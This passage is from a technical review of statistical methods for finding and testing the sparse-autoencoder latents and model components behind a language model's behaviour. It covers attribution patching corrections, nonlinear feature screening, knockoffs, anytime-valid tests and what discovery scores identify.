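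This screen can find interactions that correlation misses. For $y=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $\pm 1$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is never zero. Flipping $x_1$ moves $y$ up or down by 2. Signed estimates would cancel when averaged over prompts, but Kramár and colleagues average their absolute values.

False negatives have two common causes, the first of which is saturation. When only one key varies, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of a score $z$, which is nearly flat at both ends. At $z=8$ the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is only 0.00034. If the contrasting prompt lowers $z$ to 0, the weight falls by 0.50. The linear estimate multiplies the slope by the change in $z$ and gives a fall of 0.0027, about 186 times too small.

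The remedy is to recalculate the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key, the vectors that determine those weights, and to use the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $5-4.95=0.05$, a tenth of the true value. This differs from the regression example, where the true total was zero, because here the true total is nonzero and the approximation error shrinks the estimate.

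To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer $\ell$, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. They then combine the estimates as

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}|\hat I_\ell| ,$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. The divisor is $N-1$ because blocking the component's own layer removes its direct effect. In a 26-layer model where the indirect effect above passes through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives 5, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other 24 passes give 0.05 each. The combined score is 0.25, five times the original estimate.

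In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than all the alternatives tried, and the two fixes reduced the number it missed. Blocking gradients helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts. For such averages, they recommend the plain method for neurons and the attention fix for attention components.

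### A bound on what the screen missed

Kramár and colleagues also devised a test for components the screen missed. They set aside the top-ranked components, for example the first 1,024, and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates the component's own effect.

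A statistical test then checks whether the data rule out an effect of at least $\theta$ for that component. The smallest $\theta$ ruled out for every remaining component is an upper bound on the effect of any component the screen missed, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim requires every test to succeed. This bound is more useful in practice than the sure screening theorem, whose constants are unknown, although it also relies on the effects being roughly additive and normally distributed.

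The bound applies to effects measured by activation patching, so a component counts as unimportant if the rest of the network fully compensates for its removal (self-repair). Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that blocking gradients may help, because it ignores the response of one later layer at a time.

Random subsets can also reveal redundancy to some extent. In the example $\max(a,b)$, suppose each component enters a subset with probability $q$. Removing $a$ matters only if $b$ is also in the subset, so the estimated effect of $a$ is $q$ times the joint effect. With $q=0.5$, the estimate is half the joint effect, but changing half of all components would probably disrupt the model in many other ways. With $q=0.03$, the estimate is only 3% of the joint effect.

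### Corrections to attribution patching since 2024

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that corrections limited to the component itself miss it. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion,

$$\hat I + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta, \qquad \delta = a'-a ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. This requires one more backward pass per component. Half the size of $\delta^\top H\delta$ relative to $\hat I$ also serves as a warning sign that an estimate is unreliable.

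In GPT-2, an attention head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The warning sign flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Llama 3.1 8B, correcting in five small steps reduced the error for the top five heads from 19.8% to 3.5% on a task that requires identifying which of two people receives an object, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual questions.

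For the saturated attention weight, the second-order term is four times as large as the first estimate, which is a clear sign of error, but adding the term doesn't fix the estimate. It gives a fall of only 0.013 instead of 0.50, while five steps give 0.48. The attention fix of Kramár and colleagues gets this part exactly right. Zhang and Wang left the full Kramár method out of their main comparison because it works with different units, so their results are weak evidence against the fix.

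*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses real patching on a small sample of components to measure how the estimates go wrong. On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign, so adding the sample's median error to all the untested estimates reduced the average error by up to 26%. Because this shift is the same for every untested component, it can do little to improve the ranking that a screen relies on.

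Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Learning a separate correction for each component reduced the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%. These corrections can change the ranking, and they look more promising for screening.

### What refitting can recover

Iterative SIS and SOMP screen again after fitting the variables they have already chosen. Let $\ell(x)$ be the best linear prediction of $y$ from all columns, and write $y=\ell(x)+e$. The remainder $e$ is uncorrelated with every column, because otherwise a better linear prediction would exist. After fitting any set of columns, the residual is $\ell(x)$ minus the fitted part, plus $e$. Apart from sampling error, $e$ scales the residual's correlations with the other columns by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

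Refitting can therefore recover $X_4$, which has a large coefficient in $\ell(x)$. For a balanced XOR, and for $\cos2\theta$ when the columns are the coordinates of the circle, $\ell(x)$ is zero, so later rounds detect no more signal than the first. In the unbalanced XOR, $\ell(x)=0.2x_2$. Screening finds $x_2$, but the residual $(x_1-0.2)x_2$ has zero correlation with $x_1$. Adding columns such as the product $x_1x_2$ or a separate latent for each month solves the problem by letting the linear model include the missing part.

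Refitting makes redundant features harder to find, because choosing one of two near-copies lowers the other's rank, as happened with the near-duplicate tokens that SOMP skipped. A researcher who needs every component that could produce the behaviour should also keep the high-ranking columns from the first round.

Interventions can also be iterated, by leaving one component switched off and measuring the effects of the others again. In the example $\max(a,b)$, switching off $b$ has no effect at first but a full effect once $a$ is off. Switching off $a$ alone also has no effect, so another method is needed to choose it as the starting point. Correlation can help, since both $a$ and $b$ may predict the behaviour well.

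## Screening rules designed for nonlinear models

Screening again after each selection cannot recover a feature that contributes nothing to the best linear prediction. Statisticians have therefore replaced correlation with scores that also respond to curves, changes in spread or combinations of variables. Three simple functions help compare these scores. The square is $y=x_1^2$, where $x_1$ is standard normal. The normal product is $y=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The sign product is also $y=x_1x_2$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so $y$ is their exclusive-or. SIS misses the relevant variables in all three functions because each has zero correlation with $y$.

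### Generalised linear models

A generalised linear model passes a weighted sum of the columns through a fixed curve. In logistic regression, the curve turns the sum into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal. Fan and Song's version of SIS, which Liu, Zhong and Li (2015) describe in *A selective overview of feature screening for ultrahigh-dimensional data*, fits such a model to each standardised column on its own,

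$$(\hat b_{j0},\hat b_{j1}) = \arg\min_{b_0,b_1}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i,\; b_0+b_1x_{ij}),$$

where $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood. It then ranks the columns by $|\hat b_{j1}|$. The sure screening property holds if every important column has a covariance with $y$ of at least order $n^{-\kappa}$, for some $\kappa<1/2$, along with some technical conditions.

Fan and Song also proved that, in an infinitely large sample, a column has a coefficient of zero exactly when its covariance with $y$ is zero. Their method therefore misses the same three functions as SIS, although it suits binary outcomes better.

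Ranking by the coefficient can even be worse than SIS when latents are rare. If a latent is active on only one prompt and the model refused that prompt, the fitted coefficient is infinite and the latent goes to the top of the list. Fan, Samworth and Wu instead rank columns by the likelihood of the fitted regression. If the model refuses half of 4,000 prompts, a latent active only on one refused prompt raises the log-likelihood by about 0.7, while a latent active only on twenty refused prompts raises it by about 14.

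### A smooth curve for each variable

Fan, Feng and Song replaced the straight line with a curve. For each column, they estimate $f_j(x)=E[Y\mid X_j=x]$ from splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and rank the columns by

$$\|\hat f_j\|_n^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat f_j(x_{ij})^2 .$$

With $y$ centred at zero, this is the variance that the curve explains. The curve explains all of the variance for the square, but it is flat for either product because $E[x_1x_2\mid x_1]=x_1E[x_2]=0$.

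The extra flexibility of a curve only slightly increases how much variance a feature can explain by chance. If each curve uses five spline functions, the best of 425,984 independent noise columns would explain about 0.85% of the variance over 4,000 prompts, compared with 0.56% for a straight line.

The guarantee assumes that $y$ is a sum of smooth functions, one for each column, plus noise. It also requires each column to have a density bounded away from zero and infinity. A latent that is exactly zero on most prompts violates this condition because it has no density. It also has too few non-zero values to fit a curve.

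### Distance correlation

"Model-free" screening methods, which don't assume any particular regression model, can still miss nonlinear relationships. SIRS, for example, correlates each column with whether $y$ falls below a threshold, and averages the squared result over many thresholds. It misses a dependence on $x_1^2$ because $x_1$ and $-x_1$ give the same $y$ and their contributions cancel.

Distance correlation is more general. Take independent copies $(X',Y')$ and $(X'',Y'')$ of the pair $(X,Y)$, and define the distance covariance by

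$$\mathrm{dcov}^2(X,Y)=E|X-X'||Y-Y'|+E|X-X'|\,E|Y-Y'|-2E|X-X'||Y-Y''| .$$

The distance covariance $\mathrm{dcov}(X,Y)$ measures whether prompts that differ in $X$ also tend to differ in $Y$. Dividing it by $\sqrt{\mathrm{dcov}(X,X)\,\mathrm{dcov}(Y,Y)}$ gives the distance correlation, which is zero if and only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

Li, Zhong and Zhu (2013) used distance correlation for screening in *Feature Screening via Distance Correlation Learning*. They proved the sure screening property without assuming a regression model. Their proof requires that extreme values are rare enough and that every important column has a squared distance correlation of at least order $n^{-\kappa}$, again with $\kappa<1/2$.

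The method detects the normal product as well as the square. For a given $x_1$, the normal product has mean zero and standard deviation $|x_1|$, so $x_1$ affects the spread of $y$ but not its average. Squaring both the column and the score also detects this, with a correlation of 0.5, and takes less computation. In the sign product, each variable on its own is independent of $y$, so its distance correlation with $y$ is zero.

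Distance correlation offers no advantage over SIS when a latent is either on or off and the behaviour score is 0 or 1. For such values $|x-x'|=(x-x')^2$, so the squared distance covariance reduces to $4\,\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)^2$. The distance correlation then equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation and ranks latents in the same order as SIS. Computing it directly from all pairs of prompts takes about as many operations as HOLP. Distance correlation is more useful for neurons, whose activations vary continuously, and for behaviours rated on a scale.

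The Kolmogorov filter of Mai and Zou, designed for yes-or-no outcomes, ranks each column by the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the two groups. Its guarantee requires the gaps of relevant columns to exceed those of irrelevant ones by more than $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, which is 0.057 for the table of latents. If the model refuses half the prompts, even a latent active only on refused prompts would have to be active on at least 114 of them to have a gap that large.

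Li and colleagues note that distance correlation also works with several responses or a group of columns. A researcher could score each latent against refusal, flattery and lying together, and find one that affects only whether two of them occur together. Grouping the columns also detects the sign product, because the pair $(x_1,x_2)$ has a distance correlation of 0.53 with $y$. But testing every pair of latents this way would take about 4,000 times as long as correlating every product with the score.

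Distance correlation screening doesn't fit a regression model to the response, so it produces no residuals for a second round of screening. Zhong and Zhu instead regress the remaining features on the selected ones and screen the residuals from that regression. Like iterative SIS, this approach can recover $X_4$ in Fan and Lv's cancellation example.

### Screening for interactions

Methods that search for products of columns usually assume heredity to avoid testing every pair. Strong heredity means that two variables can interact only if each has its own effect, while weak heredity requires this of at least one. Liu and colleagues mention a two-stage method that assumes weak heredity and a forward selection method that assumes strong heredity. With a shortlist of 482 latents, weak heredity leaves about 205 million products to test and strong heredity about 116,000, compared with 91 billion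 for all pairs.

Neither assumption holds for the normal or sign product, where no variable has an effect of its own. The unbalanced exclusive-or satisfies only weak heredity, because just one of its variables correlates with $y$. Heredity is more plausible for combinations such as "harmful and detailed", where both properties normally correlate with refusal.

Liu and colleagues also warn that product columns are likely to be highly correlated, which can violate the conditions for sure screening. Centring reduces this problem. If three independent variables each have mean 1 and variance 1, the products $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ have a correlation of 1/3. Centring the variables before multiplying reduces the correlation to zero. Latents are never negative, so researchers should centre them first too.

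### Average curvature and Stein's identity

In *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) put the information about all pairs into one matrix. They assume that $y$ is an unknown function $g$ of a few columns, plus noise, and that $g$ is smooth enough for a neural network to approximate. The method selects the columns without training a network.

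It uses a second-order version of Stein's identity. For one standard normal variable, integrating by parts twice gives

$$E[g(x)(x^2-1)] = E[g''(x)] .$$

The left side can be estimated from data, while the right side is the average curvature of the unknown function. For several variables with joint density $P$, the factor $x^2-1$ becomes the matrix $T(x)=\nabla^2P(x)/P(x)$, and

$$A=E[y\,T(x)]=E[\nabla^2 g(x)], \qquad T(x)=\Sigma^{-1}xx^\top\Sigma^{-1}-\Sigma^{-1} \ \text{ for normal data.}$$

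Entry $(j,k)$ of $A$ is the average of $\partial^2g/\partial x_j\partial x_k$, so row $j$ and column $j$ are zero if $g$ does not depend on $x_j$. For example, if $g$ is a network that multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ and then applies a function $f$, then $A = W_1^\top E[\nabla^2 f]\,W_1$. Irrelevant inputs have zero columns in $W_1$, so their rows and columns in $A$ are also zero.

Du and colleagues select variables by first estimating $A$ as the average of $y_iT(x_i)$ over the data. They then take the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues and keep every variable with a large enough weight in them. With high probability, this selects exactly the right variables if $n$ is at least a constant times $p^2$, plus a term that depends on the desired certainty. For 425,984 latents, $p^2$ is about $1.8\times10^{11}$. Ignoring the constant, 4,000 prompts would be enough for only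 63 columns.

For larger tables, the method therefore first screens the columns by ranking them by the absolute diagonal entries $|\hat A_{jj}|$ and keeping a fraction of order $n^{-1/3}$. It recalculates and repeats this until about $n^{1/3}$ columns are left, then uses the eigenvectors. Screening lowers the required sample to the order of $s\log p$, where $s$ is the size of the support. For 4,000 prompts, $n^{1/3}$ is about 16, so a support of 20 would not fit unless the constant multiplying $n^{1/3}$ is larger than one.

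If the columns are independent and standard normal, the diagonal entry is

$$A_{jj}=E[y(x_j^2-1)]=\mathrm{cov}(y,x_j^2).$$

The screening step is then SIS applied to squared columns. For the square, the entry is 2. For the normal product, the part of the matrix that belongs to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and both variables have large weights in the eigenvectors. The selection step would find the pair, but the screening step comes first and gives both variables a score of zero. In a large table, they would pass screening only by chance. Ranking each column by its largest off-diagonal entry would keep them, but that amounts to testing every pairwise product.

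The sign product has no density, so Stein's identity does not apply. The formula for normal data still gives the same matrix, and its eigenvectors again identify the pair. The screening step fails because $x_j^2-1$ is zero for every ±1 column, relevant or not.

| Score | Square | Normal product | Sign product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation or logistic coefficient | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Smooth curve | Finds | Misses | Misses |
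| Distance correlation, one column at a time | Finds | Finds | Misses |
| Diagonal of $A$ | Finds | Misses | Misses |
| Eigenvectors of $A$ | Finds | Finds | Finds, but without a guarantee |
| Correlation with every square and product | Finds | Finds | Finds |

The matrix $A$ also misses linear effects, which have no curvature. For $y=x_1+x_2^2$, it detects only $x_2$. Du and colleagues recommend SIS for linear models, and a researcher who doesn't know the shape of the relationship should use both SIS and $A$.

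Their proof for the screening step also contains an error. It assumes that the average absolute curvature $E|\partial^2g/\partial x_j^2|$ is large for every relevant variable and treats it as the size of the diagonal entry. But the diagonal entry averages the signed curvature, so positive and negative values can cancel. For example, a small network that outputs $x-1$ above 1, $x+1$ below −1 and 0 in between has an average absolute curvature of 0.48 but a diagonal entry of zero. Assuming instead that the signed average is far from zero would repair the proof.

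### Experiments with the curvature method

The formula for $T(x)$ contains the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the sample covariance matrix has no inverse when the data have more columns than rows. Du and colleagues therefore estimate the inverse either by shrinking the sample covariance matrix towards a simpler one or by assuming that most entries of the inverse are zero. They tested the second approach on normally distributed data with 2,000 rows and 3,000 columns. It found every relevant column when neighbouring columns had a correlation of up to 0.2, but 93% at a correlation of 0.5 and 79% at 0.6. Even at 0.6, it selected only about one irrelevant column per run.

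The main simulations used five nonlinear functions, each with five relevant columns. With 2,000 columns, the version with screening usually did better than two methods that train networks, LassoNet and Deep Feature Selection (DFS), though DFS improved considerably with more rows. The method was also faster on 5,000 rows and 200 columns, taking 0.85 seconds to select the variables and then train a network on them, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 seconds for DFS and 8.9 to 13.2 seconds for LassoNet.

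None of the five functions tests a pure interaction. The most complex one includes the product of $z_1^2$ and $z_2^4+2z_2^2-10\cos z_2$, but the second factor averages about −1.07. The diagonal entry for $z_1$ is therefore −2.13, so the screening step can detect $z_1$ without considering $z_2$. Good results on this function are weak evidence of how the step would handle products like the normal one.

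Du and colleagues also analysed genetic data from 755 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease to find variants related to scores on a cognitive test. They first used ordinary SIS to reduce more than 620,000 variants to 377, a step that could have removed variants with purely nonlinear effects. Their method then selected 24 of the 377. LassoNet and DFS also selected 24 each, and both lists shared two variants with the list from Du and colleagues' method. Two random lists of 24 from the 377 would share 1.5 variants on average, so this overlap is no evidence that the methods found the right variants.

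As further support, the paper cites earlier studies linking many of the selected genes to the brain. But the ordinary lasso was the only method to select a variant in *TOMM40*, a gene next to *APOE*, the strongest common genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The example is therefore weak evidence for preferring a nonlinear method here.

### A hidden layer as the input

The unknown function could be the later part of a language model, with one layer's activations as its input. Du and colleagues did not try this, and several of their assumptions would fail here.

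The latents of one layer have no joint density. In Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder computes all 16,384 latents from the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream, so their values lie on a surface of at most 2,304 dimensions. The stream may have a density, but nobody knows its formula, and the formula for normal data could be badly wrong. There is also no reason to expect the output to depend on only a few of the 2,304 entries. Without screening, the guarantee would require about 5.3 million prompts, ignoring the constant factor.

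Near-duplicate columns also make $\hat A_{jj}$ noisier. If two standardised columns have a correlation of 0.99 and are unrelated to the rest, their diagonal entries in $\Sigma^{-1}$ are about 50 instead of 1. The noise in $\hat A_{jj}$ grows by the same factor, while the curvature it estimates stays the same. Reducing the noise to its former level would take about 2,500 times as many prompts.

The later layers also use more than one row of the table. Attention heads read the activations on earlier tokens. These are related to the activations on the last token, so the effect of those earlier activations on the output is not independent noise. When the columns are latents, the later layers also receive the part of the stream that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

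A researcher who can change activations could avoid some of these problems. Adding independent normal noise $\delta$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to the stream on one prompt, and leaving the earlier tokens unchanged, gives

$$E\left[y\left(\frac{\delta\delta^\top}{\sigma^4}-\frac{I}{\sigma^2}\right)\right]=E[\nabla^2g(a+\delta)],$$

where $a$ is the original stream vector. The distribution of the noise is known exactly, and its entries are uncorrelated. Estimating the whole matrix would still take a very large number of runs, and strong noise could push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

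Using the network's gradients is much more efficient. As in attribution patching, one backward pass gives $\partial g/\partial x_j$ for every activation, without assuming anything about the distribution of the inputs. The mean squared derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 4 for the square, 1 for the normal product and 1 for the sign product, and it is zero for irrelevant variables. A second backward pass, starting from $\partial g/\partial x_1=x_2$, identifies $x_2$ as the other variable in the product.

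Gradients require an output that changes smoothly with the activations, such as the log-probability of starting an answer with a refusal. A rating of a finished answer doesn't, because the model generates text by choosing discrete tokens. Correlation, distance correlation and Stein's identity can use the rating directly. Gradients can also be large for latents that are never active on the prompts, so researchers should also consider the latents' actual activations.

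### Selection by training a network

Another option is to train a new network on the table and penalise it for using many columns. Dinh and Ho (2020) studied this approach in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*. If $w_j$ contains all the first-layer weights attached to column $j$, the group lasso minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\|w_j\| .$$

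The penalty tends to set all the weights of a column to zero together. It also shrinks the weights of relevant columns, so Dinh and Ho train the network a second time and divide each term $\|w_j\|$ by a power of its size in the first fit. If the power is one and two columns had sizes of 1 and 0.01 in the first fit, the second column's term is weighted 100 times as heavily as the first's.

They proved that this two-step method selects exactly the relevant columns as the number of rows grows. Unlike scores for single columns, it can keep two variables that matter only in combination. But the proof keeps the number of columns fixed and assumes that the true function is a network of the chosen form. It also requires very smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU function because of its kink at zero. The result applies to the best possible fit, which training may not find. With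 425,984 latents as inputs, a first layer of 100 neurons would have about 43 million weights to learn from 4,000 prompts.

In *Deep Feature Screening*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) train an autoencoder to compress all the columns into a short code, which must also predict $y$ in the supervised version. They then rank the original columns by a version of distance correlation with the code. For the sign product, both columns score high if the code keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, but both score zero if it keeps only their product. The code must also help to reconstruct the table, so columns that vary a lot can rank high even if they have nothing to do with the behaviour.

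Their version of distance correlation replaces values with ranks, which limits the influence of extreme activations. However, it gives equal values different ranks. A latent that is zero on 3,990 of 4,000 prompts would therefore get arbitrary ranks on those 3,990, and the ten prompts where it is active would hardly affect its score.

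## Testing the shortlist for false positives and for causal effect

The sure screening property concerns only whether a shortlist misses relevant latents. A list of all 425,984 latents would satisfy it, so the property doesn't limit how many useless latents a shortlist contains. It also doesn't show whether a latent causes a behaviour. Replacing correlation with distance correlation or a trained network solves neither problem. The researcher has to test the shortlisted latents separately, on new prompts and by intervention.

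### Selection bias and sample splitting

Suppose all 425,984 latents are independent normal noise, and a researcher keeps the 482 with the highest absolute correlations over 4,000 prompts. Their correlations average about 0.056 in absolute value. The researcher then standardises these latents, flips the sign of those with negative correlations and adds them all up. The chance correlations add up to $482\times0.056\approx26.8$, while the unrelated parts of the latents grow only to about $\sqrt{482}\approx22$. The correlation of the sum with the score is therefore

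$$\frac{26.8}{\sqrt{26.8^2+482}} \approx 0.77 .$$

On new prompts it would be about zero. This is selection bias. Latents look good on the data used to choose them even if they are useless.

The bias also exaggerates real signals. A latent with a true correlation of 0.04 makes this shortlist only when its measured correlation exceeds 0.051, which happens in about 23% of samples.

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means choosing the latents on one half of the prompts and testing them on the other. With 2,000 prompts in each half, the shortlist cutoff rises from 0.051 to 0.073, so screening misses more weak signals. Only 482 latents are then tested on the second half, and keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% requires a correlation of about 0.087. Testing all 425,984 latents on all 4,000 prompts to the same standard requires 0.084, so splitting gains nothing for plain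 correlations. But the test on the second half stays valid however the researcher chose the latents, even by repeated screening or by reading their descriptions.

The halves must not share prompts or close paraphrases, and the judging half also needs good controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes experiments on two small Pythia models that used 60% of 1,200 text sequences to train the autoencoder, 20% to choose a concept for each feature and 20% to test it. Although each feature had three controls with similar average activation, one set of controls, made up of artificial features, was too easy to beat. The real features were 137 to 187 times as strongly associated with their tokens as chance would predict, while the artificial features were only 1.0 to 1.2 times as strongly associated.

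Splitting the data can't remove a misleading cue that is present in both halves. If reasoning texts often contain "therefore", a latent for that word will pass the test on any random half of the data. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that latents chosen by comparing reasoning text with other text may mostly track surface cues. Their simplified analysis suggests this could happen because an autoencoder's sparsity penalty can favour a stable cue over the more varied activity that makes up the behaviour.

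### How knockoffs work

Sample splitting tests whether a latent's relationship with the score is real, but not whether it exists only because the latent is correlated with another one. In the earlier example, latent A, for weapon words, ranked high only because it had a correlation of 0.8 with latent B, for harmful requests. Model-X knockoffs address this case by aiming to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected latents that add no information about the score once the others are known.

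1. Make an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every latent without using the scores. The copies must have the property that swapping any latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Predict the score from the latents and knockoffs together, for example with a lasso-penalised logistic regression. Let $b_j$ be the coefficient of latent $j$ and $\tilde b_j$ that of its knockoff.
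3. Compute $W_j = |b_j|-|\tilde b_j|$.
4. For a target rate $q$, find the smallest threshold $t$ such that

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}} \le q ,$$

and select every latent with $W_j\ge t$.

The knockoff of A also has a correlation of 0.8 with B, so A has no advantage over it. For any such useless latent, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with $W_j$ below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones have $W_j$ above $t$. Because of the 1 in the numerator, at a target of 10% the method selects either at least ten latents or none, so it would normally find nothing if a behaviour depended on only five.

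### Knockoffs on autoencoder latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to select latents in Pythia-70M that distinguish positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences. The layer 3 autoencoder has 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar tested the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them.

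The guarantee requires the true joint distribution of the latents, which nobody knows. Enkhbayar estimated their covariance matrix and drew knockoffs as if the latents were normally distributed. He acknowledges this in the abstract, but claims in the introduction that the method requires no assumption of normality. One of the selected latents is active on only 5.2% of sentences. Its normally distributed knockoff is non-zero on almost every sentence, so swapping the two would clearly change the distribution.

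Knockoffs that match only covariances can produce false discoveries. Suppose the score is $B^2$ plus noise, where $B$ is a feature distributed symmetrically around zero, and another feature $A$ is $B^2$ plus separate noise. $A$ adds no information about the score once $B$ is known, so selecting $A$ would be a false discovery. But $A$ and $B$ have zero covariance, so such a knockoff of $A$ can be pure noise, and $A$ then predicts the score much better than its knockoff does. A correct knockoff would also contain $B^2$ and would predict the score as well as $A$ does.

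Near-duplicate latents also make the knockoff method miss real signals among all 512 latents, not just the two duplicates. Enkhbayar's construction sets the covariance between each latent and its knockoff to the latent's variance minus a constant $s$. This constant is the same for all latents and is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If two standardised latents have a correlation of 0.99, that eigenvalue is at most 0.01. Every knockoff would then have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, and the regression could hardly distinguish the latents from their knockoffs.

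Enkhbayar also reads too much into the results. The 10% target is an average over repetitions, so it does not mean that at most 13 of these 129 latents are false. The other 75% of the latents may still carry signal that the test was too weak to detect. The paper reports that the selected latents had values of $W$ 5.4 times as large as the typical size of $W$ among the rest. But $W$ defined the two groups, so this is selection bias again. Dividing pure normal noise in the same way gives a ratio of about 2. The reported accuracy of 77.4% in classifying the reviews was measured on the training sentences.

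Knockoffs can still follow SIS if the two steps use different prompts. The first 2,000 prompts would reduce the 425,984 latents to 482, and the other 2,000 would be enough to estimate a covariance matrix for those 482. Enkhbayar was able to use the same sentences for both steps because the choice of 512 latents did not depend on the labels. In both cases, testing only the selected latents changes the question slightly, because a latent may pass as a proxy for one that was not selected.

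### Tests that allow early stopping

A p-value is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. A researcher who checks the p-value after each of ten equal batches, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, will get a false positive about 19% of the time when the latent has no effect. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the latent has no effect, so in that case it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. An e-process updates the e-value as data arrive, and the 5% limit holds whenever the researcher stops.

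In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera builds an e-process for each latent from paired ablations, which switch a component off. A simple version would compare the effects of switching off the latent and a matched control on each new prompt. The e-value would start at 1 and be multiplied by 1.5 whenever the latent has the larger effect and by 0.5 otherwise. If each is equally likely to have the larger effect, the average factor is $(1.5+0.5)/2=1$, as required.

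To control the false discovery rate at $q$ among $m$ latents, the researcher finds the largest $k$ for which $k$ latents have e-values of at least $m/(kq)$, and selects those latents. With 482 latents and $q=0.1$, selecting 50 requires each to have an e-value of at least about 96. A latent that beats its control on 80% of prompts would typically reach that value after about 25 prompts. The rule controls the false discovery rate however the latents depend on each other.

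Khera tested the method on an artificial task where the right answers were known. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops related methods for researchers who monitor an intervention experiment as it runs or steer it towards suspected failures. Both approaches test causal effects instead of correlations, but ablations can still miss latents that substitute for each other.

### What discovery scores identify

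Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked whether the scores that researchers use to find latents determine what an intervention on them will do. If $H$ is the vector of activations, $F(H)$ the model's output and $\Delta(H)$ the change that the researcher makes, the approximate effect is

$$\alpha = E\left[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\right].$$

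Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution. It uses the same gradient approximation as attribution patching, but applies it to whatever change the researcher intends to make.

They proved that no score computed only from activations and outputs determines $\alpha$ in general. Take two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, a direction $v$ perpendicular to $x_1-x_2$, and the functions

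$$F_t(x) = F(x)+t\,v^\top(x-x_1).$$

For every $t$, $F_t$ gives the same outputs as $F$ on both prompts, so every correlation, rank test and regression coefficient stays the same. But the effect of a small step along $v$ depends on $t$ and can take any value.

The argument applies to directions in which the observed prompts do not vary. In the paper's experiments, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering direction lay outside the observed variation. A high percentage is expected because Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups with the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. Eleven prompts vary in at most ten directions, and almost any direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions lies mostly outside those ten.

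A second result applies even when the prompts vary in every direction. Suppose a researcher regresses the output on a latent and uses the slope to predict an intervention's effect, $\rho$. Then

$$\rho-\alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}.$$

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. The last column below adds the actual average effect of the full change.

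| Activations, equally likely | Output | Change | Regression's prediction | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=-1$ or $1$ | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two identical latents | Value of latent 2 | Add 1 to latent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x=0$ or $2$ | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the $x^3$ example, the Stein residual measures the difference between the slope connecting the two observed points and the slope at those points. In the example with identical latents, the regression assigns latent 2's effect to latent 1, and the omitted-variable term accounts for this. Setting $x$ to 0 produces the edit-gradient covariance because the change is largest where the model is most sensitive. In that case, though, the regression predicts the actual effect correctly, while attribution predicts twice that effect because it describes small changes and a full ablation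 may not be small.

### How well the scores predict interventions

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, adding numbers and giving the last letter of a word. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to measure effects.

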